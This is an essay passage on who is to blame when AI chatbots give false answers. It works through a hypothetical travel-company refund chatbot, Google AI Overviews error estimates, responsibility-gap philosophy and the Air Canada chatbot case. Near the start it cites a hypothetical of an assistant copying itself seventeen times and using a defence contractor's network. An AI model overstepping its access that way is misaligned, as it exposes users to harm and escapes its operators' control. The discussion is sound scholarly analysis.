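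Courts may need an answer sooner than philosophers do. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a family's internet connection. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action of an AI to a human being, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into separate agents with stable goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law will need thick identity as well, because penalising the wrong AI will not deter the one that did the harm.

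In the refund example, thin identity is easy to establish because every wrong answer came from the travel company's chat window. Thick identity would add little, because the chatbot has no lasting goals that a penalty could frustrate. Counting will matter more for agents that run for months and create other agents.

### Whether a later version can answer for an earlier one

Suppose the developer retrains the model in June, and a customer complains in July about what the chatbot told her in May. The chatbot still has the same name and chat window, and it apologises. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways of thinking about an AI self, including as a lineage of successive versions. On that view, the chatbot that apologises might be the same one that misled her.

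Arbel and colleagues compare an agent whose parts change over time to the Ship of Theseus, whose sailors replace its planks one by one until none of the originals is left. They point out that appealing to psychological continuity doesn't settle how much change an agent can survive. *This Is So Claude!* also discusses an account on which AI systems of a given kind count as the same system only if they are equally trustworthy in the same contexts. If retraining cut the chatbot's errors about refunds from one in ten to one in a thousand, the new version would be a different system, so the developer could never reform the system that made the errors.

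A clerk who stops being careless is still the person who misled the customer. The July version, however, has no memory of May and no longer has the fault, so in the attributability sense there is nothing left in it to blame. It could still explain what had gone wrong and tell the customer where to apply, as a new employee might for a colleague who had left. We don't think less of the new employee for the mistake or take her apology as a confession.

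The travel company is the same company in July as in May. It keeps the transcripts and has the money from the late claims. If we blame the lineage, that is probably because one company is responsible for all the versions. If the developer sold the model to another firm, which offered it under a new name, few customers would complain to the new owner.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It points out that every copy of a model generation has the same weights, the settings that training adjusts, so the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of the document, also want Claude to consider how many people a harm would affect. They note that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views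 could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

This amounts to asking the model to treat each answer as a rule that all its copies will follow. That is a sensible way to decide what to say, no matter which candidate one would blame for an error.

Correlation between errors can change the range of possible losses without changing the expected loss. In the refund example, each conversation has its own one-in-ten chance of going wrong, so very nearly 100,000 customers in a million hear "60". If instead an update to the model has a one-in-ten chance of making it say "60" to everybody, the expected loss is still $400,000. But there is now a nine-in-ten chance that nobody loses anything and a one-in-ten chance that the chatbot misleads a million people, of whom 20,000 lose $200 each, a total of $4 million.

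A fully correlated error is also harder for customers to catch and easier for the travel company to catch. If the errors are independent, a customer who asks twice in separate conversations has only a 1% chance of hearing "60" both times, and an 18% chance of hearing two different figures and realising that something is wrong. If every copy says "60", asking again only makes her more confident. The company could find this error with a single test question, so it seems more blameworthy for missing it than for missing independent errors.

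Courts have counted a falsehood repeated in print both as one wrong and as many. In *Duke of Brunswick v Harmer* (1849), an English court let the Duke sue over an article that was about seventeen years old, because his agent had just bought a copy and each sale counted as a new publication. Most American states count a whole edition as one publication, which protects publishers from endless lawsuits. Neither rule is meant to establish how many wrongs there really were. Whether the fully shared mistake is one wrong and the scattered mistakes are 100,000 may matter less than who suffered and how badly.

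### How small harms add up

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

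Parfit thinks these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He identifies several mistakes in how people think about shared effects, including looking only at the effects of single acts, ignoring very small chances, and ignoring very small effects on each of a large number of people.

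A manager at the travel company could easily make the mistake of ignoring small chances. Any one conversation has a 0.2% chance of costing the customer $200, an expected loss of 40 cents, and she might think this too little to worry about. Parfit's example is an engineer who ignores one-in-a-million risks in each component of a nuclear reactor. If there are many reactors with many such components, and each component runs the risk every day, there will soon be a catastrophe.

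Suppose a small travel firm used the same chatbot for 500 customers. On average, one of them would lose $200, and there would be about a 37% chance (0.998^500) that nobody lost anything. With a million customers, a total loss close to $400,000 is practically certain. The risk to each customer is the same, but only the small firm has a realistic chance that none of its customers will lose money. Whether knowing such a rate is enough to make anyone blameworthy depends on how specific their knowledge has to be.

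If each thread is a separate agent, the $400,000 is divided among 100,000 agents, somewhat as the torturers divide the pain. But the company that put the chatbot online is more like one torturer who presses all thousand buttons, and nobody would excuse him just because no single press had a noticeable effect.

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), doubts that cases like Parfit's really exist. He argues that if a victim would report no pain at the lowest setting and agony at the highest, some turn of the switch must change his report. A torturer who doesn't know which turn that is should expect his own turn, on average, to do its share of the harm. Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that a change in what the victim reports need not mean a change in how much he suffers.

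The dispute doesn't affect the refund example, because every loss there is large enough to notice. The dispute would matter more if a chatbot made a million people very slightly more confident in a false medical claim.

A harder comparison is between 2,000 people who lose $200 each and 400,000 people who lose $1 each, a total of $400,000 either way. Most people would probably think the larger losses worse. One reason, though weaker than it looks, is that each further dollar lost hurts more when a person has fewer left. If the value of money rises with the logarithm of the amount, as economists often assume, the 2,000 large losses are only about 5% worse in total when everyone has $2,000 to spend that month, and about 38% worse when everyone has $400.

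Some philosophers would refuse to add up the losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man who is trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many viewers there are, since no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

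That seems right about Jones, but it works less well for money. If we compared only individual complaints, it would be worse for one person to lose $200 than for 400,000 people to lose $1 each. Yet those 400,000 people could cover that person's whole loss by giving a twentieth of a cent each. A bank employee who takes a dollar from each of 400,000 accounts has stolen $400,000, even if no customer would bother to complain. Small losses are also worse in practice because an error nobody complains about is likely to last longer, and because they are harder to compensate.

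### Customers who heard the wrong deadline and lost nothing

Of the 100,000 customers who heard "60", 98,000 lost no money. One argument that the company wronged them anyway is that it exposed each of them to a 2% chance of losing $200. Similarly, a pedestrian can be angry with a driver who speeds through a red light and just misses her.

However, if exposing people to the risk is what wrongs them, the company also wronged the 900,000 customers who heard the right deadline, because they faced the same risk as everyone else before the software generated an answer. There would be a million wrongs regardless of how many people the chatbot misled. One could accept this conclusion, but the argument would no longer be about being misinformed.

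A better argument appeals to what the company owes the people it addresses, assuming it speaks through the chatbot. Löhr's point that a false statement gives the person addressed a complaint seems to hold even if she never relies on the statement. If a friend carelessly tells you the bank is open on Sunday and you happen to go on Monday, you have lost nothing, but you might still tell him to be more careful.

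The strength of the complaint seems to depend on the fault behind the answer. If the company had lied to make people claim late, it would have wronged all 100,000, including those who claimed on the second day, because it would have tried to use each of them. If no reasonable precaution could have prevented the error, it would be odd to say that the company had wronged anybody, even the 2,000 who lost money. Carelessness falls in between, giving a mild complaint to a customer who was planning around the deadline and hardly any to one who asked out of curiosity and soon forgot the answer.

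So we can't read the number of wrongs off the number of false answers. Published estimates of AI errors usually report false answers.

### Counting the errors in Google's AI Overviews

The best-known estimate concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test them and published the results in April 2026, in a story the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used the Gemini 2 model, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3.

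According to the story, this means tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation starts from Google's five trillion searches a year:

5 trillion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 9% ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

TechSpot reported 57 million, which matches an error rate of 10%. Both figures assume that every search shows an overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers*, reported up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour, which is consistent with half of all searches showing an overview.

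A newer measurement suggests the share may be much lower. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and only 13.7% produced an overview. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. However, trending searches are not typical (more than half of these were about sport), and the tests ran only from the United States.

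The table shows how much the estimate changes. The 3% error rate is a hypothetical figure that illustrates what would follow if everyday searches were easier than test questions.

| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers an hour if 9% are wrong | Wrong answers an hour if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 8.6 million |
| 13.7% | 7.0 million | 2.3 million |

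Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replied for Oumi that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on Google's corrected version. This is a fair answer to the complaint about mistakes, but it doesn't address whether the questions resemble real searches, because the corrected version keeps about a quarter of the original questions.

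Webb's account also shows that the test was smaller than the headline number suggests. Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews. When a search produced no overview, Oumi's software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. Google says that it shows overviews when it is highly confident in their quality, so retrying may have produced some overviews that users would seldom see. On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, errors fell from 11% to 6%, a difference of about eight answers, which could be due to chance.

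The error rate also depends on whether one counts overviews or claims. Oumi marked an overview correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and used an AI model to compare each claim with the web pages that the overview cited. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. Although 2.7% is much lower than 9%, it amounts to 2,609 contradicted claims, or about one for every three overviews. These figures don't measure truth directly, since an overview can accurately repeat a page that is wrong.

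Even if we could count false answers exactly, we would not know how many people believed them. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and read in the overview that there were no credible reports of his death. A newspaper headline about the death appeared directly below, so the answer confused him more than it misled him. Another overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Many people might believe the wrong date without being harmed by it.

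In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the data scientist David Bader says the worry is the scale, not the accuracy rate. But scale also multiplies the right answers. The assumptions that give 51 million wrong answers an hour also give about 520 million right ones. The article notes that Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May, so the rates may have changed again.

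### What people would otherwise have read

A defender of AI Overviews could say the total is irrelevant, because people would have read false things even without the overviews. Suppose 100 million people ask a question, and 15% of them would have come away with a wrong answer from ordinary search results. If the overview misleads only 9%, six million fewer people are misinformed.

Some evidence supports this defence. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. Those cited by overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. An earlier study by Sinan Aral and others had found the opposite, using a cruder measure. Neither study shows what people would have believed without the overviews. Someone who reads three mediocre pages may notice that they disagree, whereas an overview gives her one answer. Many people evidently don't check that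 answer, since Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

The defence also justifies the decision to offer overviews better than it excuses particular errors. Suppose 15% of the travel company's customers used to misread the deadline in the written terms, and the chatbot reduced the share who get it wrong to 10%. Introducing the chatbot would then have been an improvement. But some of the customers it misled would have read the terms correctly, and the benefit to others does little for them. They can also point out that the company could have kept the chatbot and given it a fixed reply about refunds, which would have avoided all 100,000 wrong answers.

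## Whether anyone is to blame for errors nobody foresaw

If the travel company had tested its chatbot, it could have been nearly certain that about 100,000 customers in a million would hear the wrong deadline, but it could not have known which ones. Some philosophers think that errors like these leave nobody to blame, because a person is blameworthy for an outcome only if she could control and foresee it, and nobody could control or foresee what the chatbot would tell a particular customer. The chatbot isn't blameworthy either, because it isn't a moral agent. Yet blame seems called for, and philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap. *Instrumental Robots* illustrates the problem with an autonomous weapon that does something we would call a war crime if a human had done it.

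### The learning lift

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates the problem with an example of a lift system in an office tower that learns from traffic and adjusts itself to keep waiting times short. One day it leaves an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since it was installed, so nobody could have predicted or prevented what it did. Even a proof that the system will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time would not rule out a long wait for one passenger.

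Matthias thinks such errors are unavoidable when a system learns by trial and error. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, for example, a lift-control system has to discover that idle lifts should wait there, and then unlearn this when the delegates leave. He concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does when they lack enough control over it, and that our traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge this gap. We could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he considers this unrealistic.

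Matthias applies his conclusion to legal liability as well as blame. It is less convincing about liability than about blame, because a legislature can make a manufacturer pay for harm that wasn't its fault.

### Control over the answer

The refund chatbot is easier to control than the lift. It doesn't learn from its customers, so they use the same model that somebody tested. Matthias accepts that we can learn how a trained network behaves by trying inputs on it, and he worries more about systems that keep changing. The travel company could also have used a fixed reply.

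Nobody can write fixed replies to everything people might ask a general-purpose chatbot. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of research on accountability for language models, points out that developers also can't locate and patch a model's errors as they would a bug in an ordinary program. A developer therefore probably lacks control over most individual answers, but it still controls whether the public can use the chatbot at all, much as the owner of a dog that has bitten several people controls whether to let it off the lead.

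### Foreseeing a rate and foreseeing an instance

Matthias anticipates the reply that manufacturers can foresee errors statistically. In a footnote, he says that even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. But foresight doesn't require a guarantee. We wouldn't excuse a builder who threw bricks off a roof into a busy street just because he couldn't say which brick would hit someone, or whom.

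Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, argue that a developer must be responsible for all of a neural network's outputs or for none, because we can't separate the foreseeable ones from the unforeseeable ones. A network starts with random settings, trains on randomly chosen batches of data and ends up in one of an enormous number of possible states. The data it receives in use then keep changing. Søgaard and Stamatiou think the same problem arises for people, whose brains are also products of chance and too complex to predict. On their view, machines create no new responsibility gap, because the ordinary notion of responsibility already had this problem.

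This argument seems to prove too much. Randomness in training makes it hard to predict the resulting model, but the developer can test the finished model before releasing it. Changes in what people ask are a more serious difficulty, since they can make the test results out of date. Søgaard and Stamatiou also count an event as foreseeable only if most people would give it a high probability. But if someone loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, the stranger's death is plainly foreseeable, even though there is a five-in-six chance that nobody will be hurt.

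Søgaard and Stamatiou discuss an American case that suggests a better test. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard who was helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package of fireworks from his arms. The explosion knocked over some scales a good distance away, and they injured a woman who was waiting to travel. The majority held that she had no claim, while the minority thought that a careless person is liable for every consequence of what he does. Søgaard and Stamatiou associate the majority view with the principle that a person isn't liable if the type of harm was unforeseeable. They think we can't apply this principle to neural networks, but it concerns types of harm, and an error rate is information about a type. A tester would look for wrong deadlines that make customers claim too late, whereas nobody would expect a dropped package to injure someone by way of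 a set of scales.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) considers lawyers who file documents containing material that an AI system made up. It argues that if fabrication can follow in a calculable way from how the system works and what the user types, it is a foreseeable engineering risk, and lawyers can't call it an unimaginable surprise.

Still, an error rate applies only to the kind of question that was measured. Suppose the developer knows that its model gets 5% of general factual questions wrong. It can foresee that some business will give its customers wrong information, but it doesn't know that refund deadlines are a particular problem. The travel company could easily find that out. Even then, its average error rate might hide a much higher rate among customers who write in Portuguese.

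### Blame for the release or for each error

Suppose the travel company knew the chatbot was wrong one time in ten and released it anyway. Søgaard and Stamatiou mention the view that a developer is responsible only for letting a network's outputs reach the public, not for the outputs themselves. On this view, the company's only blameworthy act was releasing the chatbot, and it would have been equally to blame if every customer had happened to get the right deadline.

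Judging firms by their conduct rather than by the outcome has some appeal when luck plays a large part. Two firms with 500 customers each might release the same untested chatbot, and a customer might lose money at only one of them. It seems unfair to think much worse of the unlucky firm. Our reactions to such cases may also be unreliable. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People who learned of a harmful outcome judged that the harm had been more probable all along, which made them readier to see negligence.

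If errors are independent, scale removes most of the luck in how many people a chatbot misleads. For a company with a million customers and a 10% error rate, choosing to release the chatbot is practically the same as choosing to mislead about 100,000 people, and it would be strange to accept blame for one but not the other.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much someone is to blame from how many things she is to blame for. A manager who approved the release made one bad decision, and she isn't 100,000 times as blameworthy because 100,000 customers heard the wrong date. But each customer can truthfully say that the false answer was her fault.

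A vaccine maker is in a similar position. If a vaccine causes a serious reaction in one person in a million and 50 million people have it, about 50 will become seriously ill, and the maker knows this before the first injection. Few people would blame the maker if the disease would have killed thousands, doctors explained the risk and no safer vaccine existed. But if the maker had skipped a cheap purification step that would have prevented 40 of the 50 reactions, it would be to blame for 40 illnesses, even though people may never find out which 40.

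Knowing an error rate removes the excuse of ignorance, but it doesn't by itself make anyone blameworthy. That depends on whether the risk was justified. The travel company would have struggled to justify a rate of one in ten. Suppose supplying the refund policy to the chatbot would have cut the rate to one in a thousand. A careful company would then have misled about 1,000 customers instead of 100,000, so carelessness accounts for about 99,000 of the errors. The customers also differ from people who accept a vaccine, because nobody told them about the risk and they could have avoided it by reading the written terms.

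Matthias himself reasons in this way about a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms. He thinks a patient who gets a false alarm can't justly blame the programmer for making the less dangerous error the more likely one. He adds that society accepts the risk because it expects the benefits to be greater. This is a good defence of the programmer, but it depends on the kind of statistical knowledge that he dismisses in his footnote about lifts.

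### Accidents

If the developer and the company were not careless, it is less clear that anyone should be blamed. Löhr reports an objection, which he attributes to Köhler and colleagues and to Daniel Tigard, that the supposed gaps may simply be accidents. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. He imagines a NASA technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. But if we can say this about the technician, it is hard to see why we can't say it about the lift.

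In other cases, there is no responsibility gap because somebody was careless. A standard example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 after a collision with a self-driving Uber car. Löhr mentions that the human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Søgaard and Stamatiou report Peter Königs's view that a responsibility gap can arise only where the harm didn't result from carelessness or malice. Few gaps would then remain, since carelessness and malice are the main reasons for blaming anyone.

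A defender of the gap could point out that the machine often replaces a person who would have been to blame. Suppose the travel company's clerks carelessly gave one customer in a thousand the wrong deadline, and the company replaced them with a carefully tested chatbot that makes mistakes just as often. Nobody would have been careless any more, so a misled customer would no longer have anyone to be angry with.

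It isn't obviously bad, however, if nobody is to blame. When a bridge falls in an unforeseeable earthquake, we don't wish that an engineer's negligence had caused it instead. The customer probably wants an explanation and an apology, and the company can offer her both. Tigard, as Søgaard and Stamatiou quote him, thinks our existing practices are enough, because we can turn to the designers and users after something goes wrong, or try to improve how the machine behaves in future.

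Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, distinguish responsibility gaps from control gaps. The distinction is useful because a lack of control can be worrying whether or not anyone is to blame. Perhaps nobody is to blame when a general-purpose chatbot gives a wrong answer about a drug dose, but that is no reason to be content with how little control anyone had over the answer.

### Many hands

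Sometimes nobody seems to be at fault because the fault is spread among many people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations* (Constantinescu and Kaptein, 2025) argues that language models make the problem worse inside organisations, where many agents interact at many levels.

At the travel company, an engineer might choose the setting that makes the software pick at random, assuming that somebody else will test important answers. The product manager might see only the average accuracy, which looks good. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 customers who lost money complain during the year, and the complaints are split equally among ten call-centre workers. Each worker hears about the problem less than once a month and thinks the customers misread the terms. These are small failings, if they are failings at all, and together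 they cost customers $400,000.

The problem extends beyond one organisation. *Accountability for large language models in health care* describes a patient who follows a chatbot's advice about how urgently to seek care and is harmed by a late diagnosis. The clinician didn't write the advice, the health authority had approved the chatbot for a less risky purpose, and the seller disclaims clinical liability. Each has a plausible defence, though the authority's doesn't explain why nobody noticed how people were using the chatbot.

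Da Silva's *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (2024) gives an older kind of example. After routine but rather sloppy maintenance, a ship takes an approved route that is riskier than the alternatives. It sinks, and people die. On traditional accounts, no individual or group is fully responsible for harm on that scale. There is some blame to assign, but it seems too little for the deaths.

One response is to blame the organisation as a whole. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a 1987 American ruling that approved the doctrine of collective knowledge in corporate criminal cases. A company can then count as knowing what its employees know between them, even if no single employee knows all of it. The travel company's staff had enough information between them to discover the error, and the company could have arranged for someone to put it together. Blaming the company for failing to do so seems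 fair, and it doesn't require any one employee to be seriously at fault. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues more generally that the AI responsibility gap reduces to the problems of many hands and collective agency.

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet all of the paper's requirements when people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. Two of these requirements are that nobody's share may exceed what they could predict, and that the shares must add up to the whole. The two conflict if, to take a simplified example, one person and one AI agent could each predict only 40% of an outcome. Their shares would then total at most 80%, leaving 20% assigned to nobody. In the model, the conflict arises once the AI agents' autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, where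 n is the size of the loop. For a pair, this threshold is one half.

The refund chatbot isn't part of such a loop, since it only answers questions. The requirement that the shares add up is also doubtful. Anyone who thinks some harms are accidents will deny that there is always blame to divide. Even for deliberate wrongs, blame needn't divide this way, because two people who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully to blame.

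### Taking responsibility without fault

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that some responsibility gaps are real and asks whether people can fill them voluntarily. He compares taking responsibility with giving consent. When a patient consents to an operation, her words make it permissible for the surgeon to do what would otherwise wrong her. Kiener thinks certain people can similarly make themselves answerable for harm an AI system has caused, by saying that they will answer for it. He rejects Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's earlier proposal that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for anything that autonomous weapons under her command may do.

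Kiener is probably right to concentrate on answerability. Saying "I take responsibility" can create a new duty to explain, but it can't change the fact that someone was careful at the time. However, taking responsibility is optional, and a chief executive may say the words because doing so is easy and then answer no questions.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* develops John Danaher's idea of "responsibilisation", which concerns the decision to use the system. People accept that a hard choice is theirs and live with the results, instead of passing it to someone else. At the travel company, a named manager might decide what error rate is acceptable and defend that figure to customers. That would also help with the problem of many hands, because she could no longer assume that somebody else had thought about the error rate.

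Trystan Goetze argues that responsibility can be vicarious, meaning that one person should answer for what another person or thing has done. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), he applies this to the people who build computer systems. They are "morally entangled" with the systems through their professional role, so they should take responsibility even for harm that wasn't their fault. Similarly, if a small child breaks a neighbour's window, her father will often apologise and offer to pay, even if he was watching her closely. We would think badly of him if he said only that he had done nothing wrong.

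The comparison with parents is stronger in one respect than it first seems. Parents answer less for their children as they grow up, but a model never becomes independent of a developer that can retrain or withdraw it. The comparison works less well for individual engineers. A thousand people may have worked on a model, some of whom have since left the company, and it isn't clear that each should feel entangled with a mistake about refunds at a firm they have never heard of.

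### When everyone was careful

Finally, suppose both firms took every reasonable precaution. The developer trained the model to admit ignorance and published its error rates. The travel company supplied the correct policy, tested thousands of questions and read every complaint. It didn't use a fixed reply because customers usually ask about deadlines in the middle of longer questions. The chatbot now gives the wrong deadline to one customer in a thousand, or about 1,000 customers in a million conversations. If people rely on the answer as often as before, 20 of them lose $200 each.

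Matthias would say that nobody can justly be blamed for these 20 losses, and that our moral practices and laws need to change to deal with such cases. If Köhler and Tigard are right, the losses are bad luck, and the lack of a culprit isn't a problem. That seems right about blame, but "accident" is an odd word for something the company expected to happen about 20 times. The vaccine is a better comparison. The company took a justified risk with other people's money. Its customers can ask it to defend that decision, so it is answerable, but it isn't blameworthy, because it has a good defence.

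Søgaard and Stamatiou's all-or-nothing choice is least attractive here, because we would have to either blame the careful developer for all 1,000 false answers or excuse a careless one for 100,000. They would prefer to set blame aside and ask whom we should restrain to prevent further harm. In this case, perhaps we should restrain nobody, since more customers might misread the written terms if the chatbot disappeared.

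Kiener's account allows the company to make itself answerable for the 20 errors as well as for releasing the chatbot. Until somebody does so, however, these customers may have nobody who must answer for the errors themselves. Goetze would say that the people who built the system ought to come forward. It does seem wrong for them to shrug off the errors, even if they would make every decision the same way again. Bernard Williams made a similar point about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We try to comfort the driver, but we would be disturbed if he were comforted too easily.

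The precautions that count as reasonable also change. If a new model would cut the error rate to one in 10,000 at no extra cost, a company that kept the old one would mislead about 900 more customers per million than necessary, and about 18 of the 20 losses would be its fault.

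## Dividing fault among developers, deployers and users

When a false answer from a travel company's chatbot does harm, the developer can blame the company for not testing the chatbot, the company can blame the developer for a faulty model, and both can blame the customer for not checking the answer. We can judge how far each party was at fault by asking what it knew, or would have known with reasonable care, and what it could have changed and how difficult or expensive that would have been. What it invited others to believe and what it gained also matter.

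Blame traditionally requires knowledge and control. Cost also matters, because nobody has to prevent every error regardless of expense. Inviting people to rely on one's information creates a duty, so a clerk at a station information desk owes a traveller more care in reading the timetable than a fellow passenger does. Gain matters least, since a charity that ran an untested chatbot would also be careless, but whoever profits from a risk can usually afford to reduce it.

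Suppose the travel company gave the chatbot its refund policy in a long file of other documents, and the chatbot still wrongly told one customer in ten that they had 60 days to claim a refund. Nobody at the company tested it, although an afternoon's work would have revealed the error and a fixed reply would have corrected it. By putting the chat window on its own website under its own name, the company invited customers to believe the answers. It saved the wages of the clerks who used to answer these questions, and it kept $400,000 in refunds that customers claimed too late. Even if the company didn't seek this money, the gain matters because a loss would soon have prompted it to look for the cause.

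The developer knew that its model sometimes gets details wrong, but didn't know about this error. Making the model much more reliable might have been expensive, but urging clients to test important answers would have cost almost nothing. The developer also invited the company to believe that the model was good enough for customer service, and earned a fee. The customer could have found the right deadline in a minute or two, and perhaps knew vaguely that chatbots make mistakes. But she didn't invite anyone to believe anything, and she gained only the time she saved by not checking. So the company seems seriously at fault, the developer slightly, and the customer hardly at all.

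### Changing one fact at a time

Now suppose the company never gave the chatbot the policy. The chatbot could only guess, and it was right nine times in ten because 30 days is a common rule. The company is then more at fault, because a moment's thought would have shown that the chatbot couldn't know the policy. The developer is less at fault in one way, since no model can be expected to know a rule nobody has told it, but more at fault in another, since it trained the model to guess when a good model would have said it didn't know.

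Suppose instead that the travel company did supply the policy, but three other clients had already told the developer that its model confuses deadlines in long documents. The developer told nobody. Its fault is now serious, because it knew about the problem and could have warned the travel company with an email. The company's fault stays about the same, because it owed its customers a test of the chatbot even without a warning. If the developer had sent the warning and the company had ignored it, the company would be more to blame and the developer less.

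Finally, suppose a link to the written terms appeared under each answer. A customer who ignored it was a little more careless than one who had to search for the terms, but how much more depends on what the link seemed to be for. "Check the deadline here before you rely on this answer" is a clear instruction. A bare link looks more like a citation supporting the answer, so it may even make her more confident in it. The link reduces the company's fault only if the company had reason to expect people to use it.

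| What happened | Developer's fault | Travel company's fault | Customer's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company supplied the policy but did not test | Slight | Serious | Very slight |
| Company never supplied the policy | Slight, for a model that guesses | Very serious | Very slight |
| Clients had warned the developer, which told nobody | Serious | Serious | Very slight |
| Customer saw a link to the policy | Slight | Serious, perhaps a little less so | Slight |

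### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

When clients had warned the developer, its fault rose and the company's did not fall, so blame is not a fixed quantity that the parties divide. Assigning each party the share of the losses it could have prevented does not make it one, because those shares can add up to more than 100%. The company could have prevented 99% of the losses by using a tested chatbot that erred once in a thousand conversations, since 20 customers would then have lost money instead of 2,000. The developer could also have prevented 99% by warning the company, if the company would have acted on the warning. The customers could have prevented all of the losses by reading the terms, which brings the total to 298%.

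Shares of fault can also add up to zero if each firm's share is measured by the losses it could have prevented on its own. Suppose the deployer supplied an outdated policy that listed 60 days, and the developer's model would have output 60 days even with the correct policy. Both firms were careless, but neither could have prevented any of the losses by being careful alone.

Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed sum. If $400,000 is owed, any amount one firm pays reduces what the other must pay. That is why juries in many American states assign percentages of fault that total 100. A customer who gets her $200 back from the travel company can't claim it again from the developer. She can still resent both firms, and learning that the developer also behaved badly gives her no reason to resent the travel company less.

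### "The chatbot answers for itself"

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* adds that the chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this advice. The airline refused his claim. Business Law Today reports that it admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

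A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care and negligently gave him misleading information through its chatbot, and that he relied on this information and lost money. He received $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

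The case is famous for calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) attributes these words to the airline, but the passage quoted in *Re* (Low, 2024) shows that the tribunal was describing what the airline was "in effect" suggesting. The airline had denied liability, without explaining why, for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website.

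The decision carries limited weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The conversation with the airline's chatbot also took place in the month ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may well have been an older, scripted kind.

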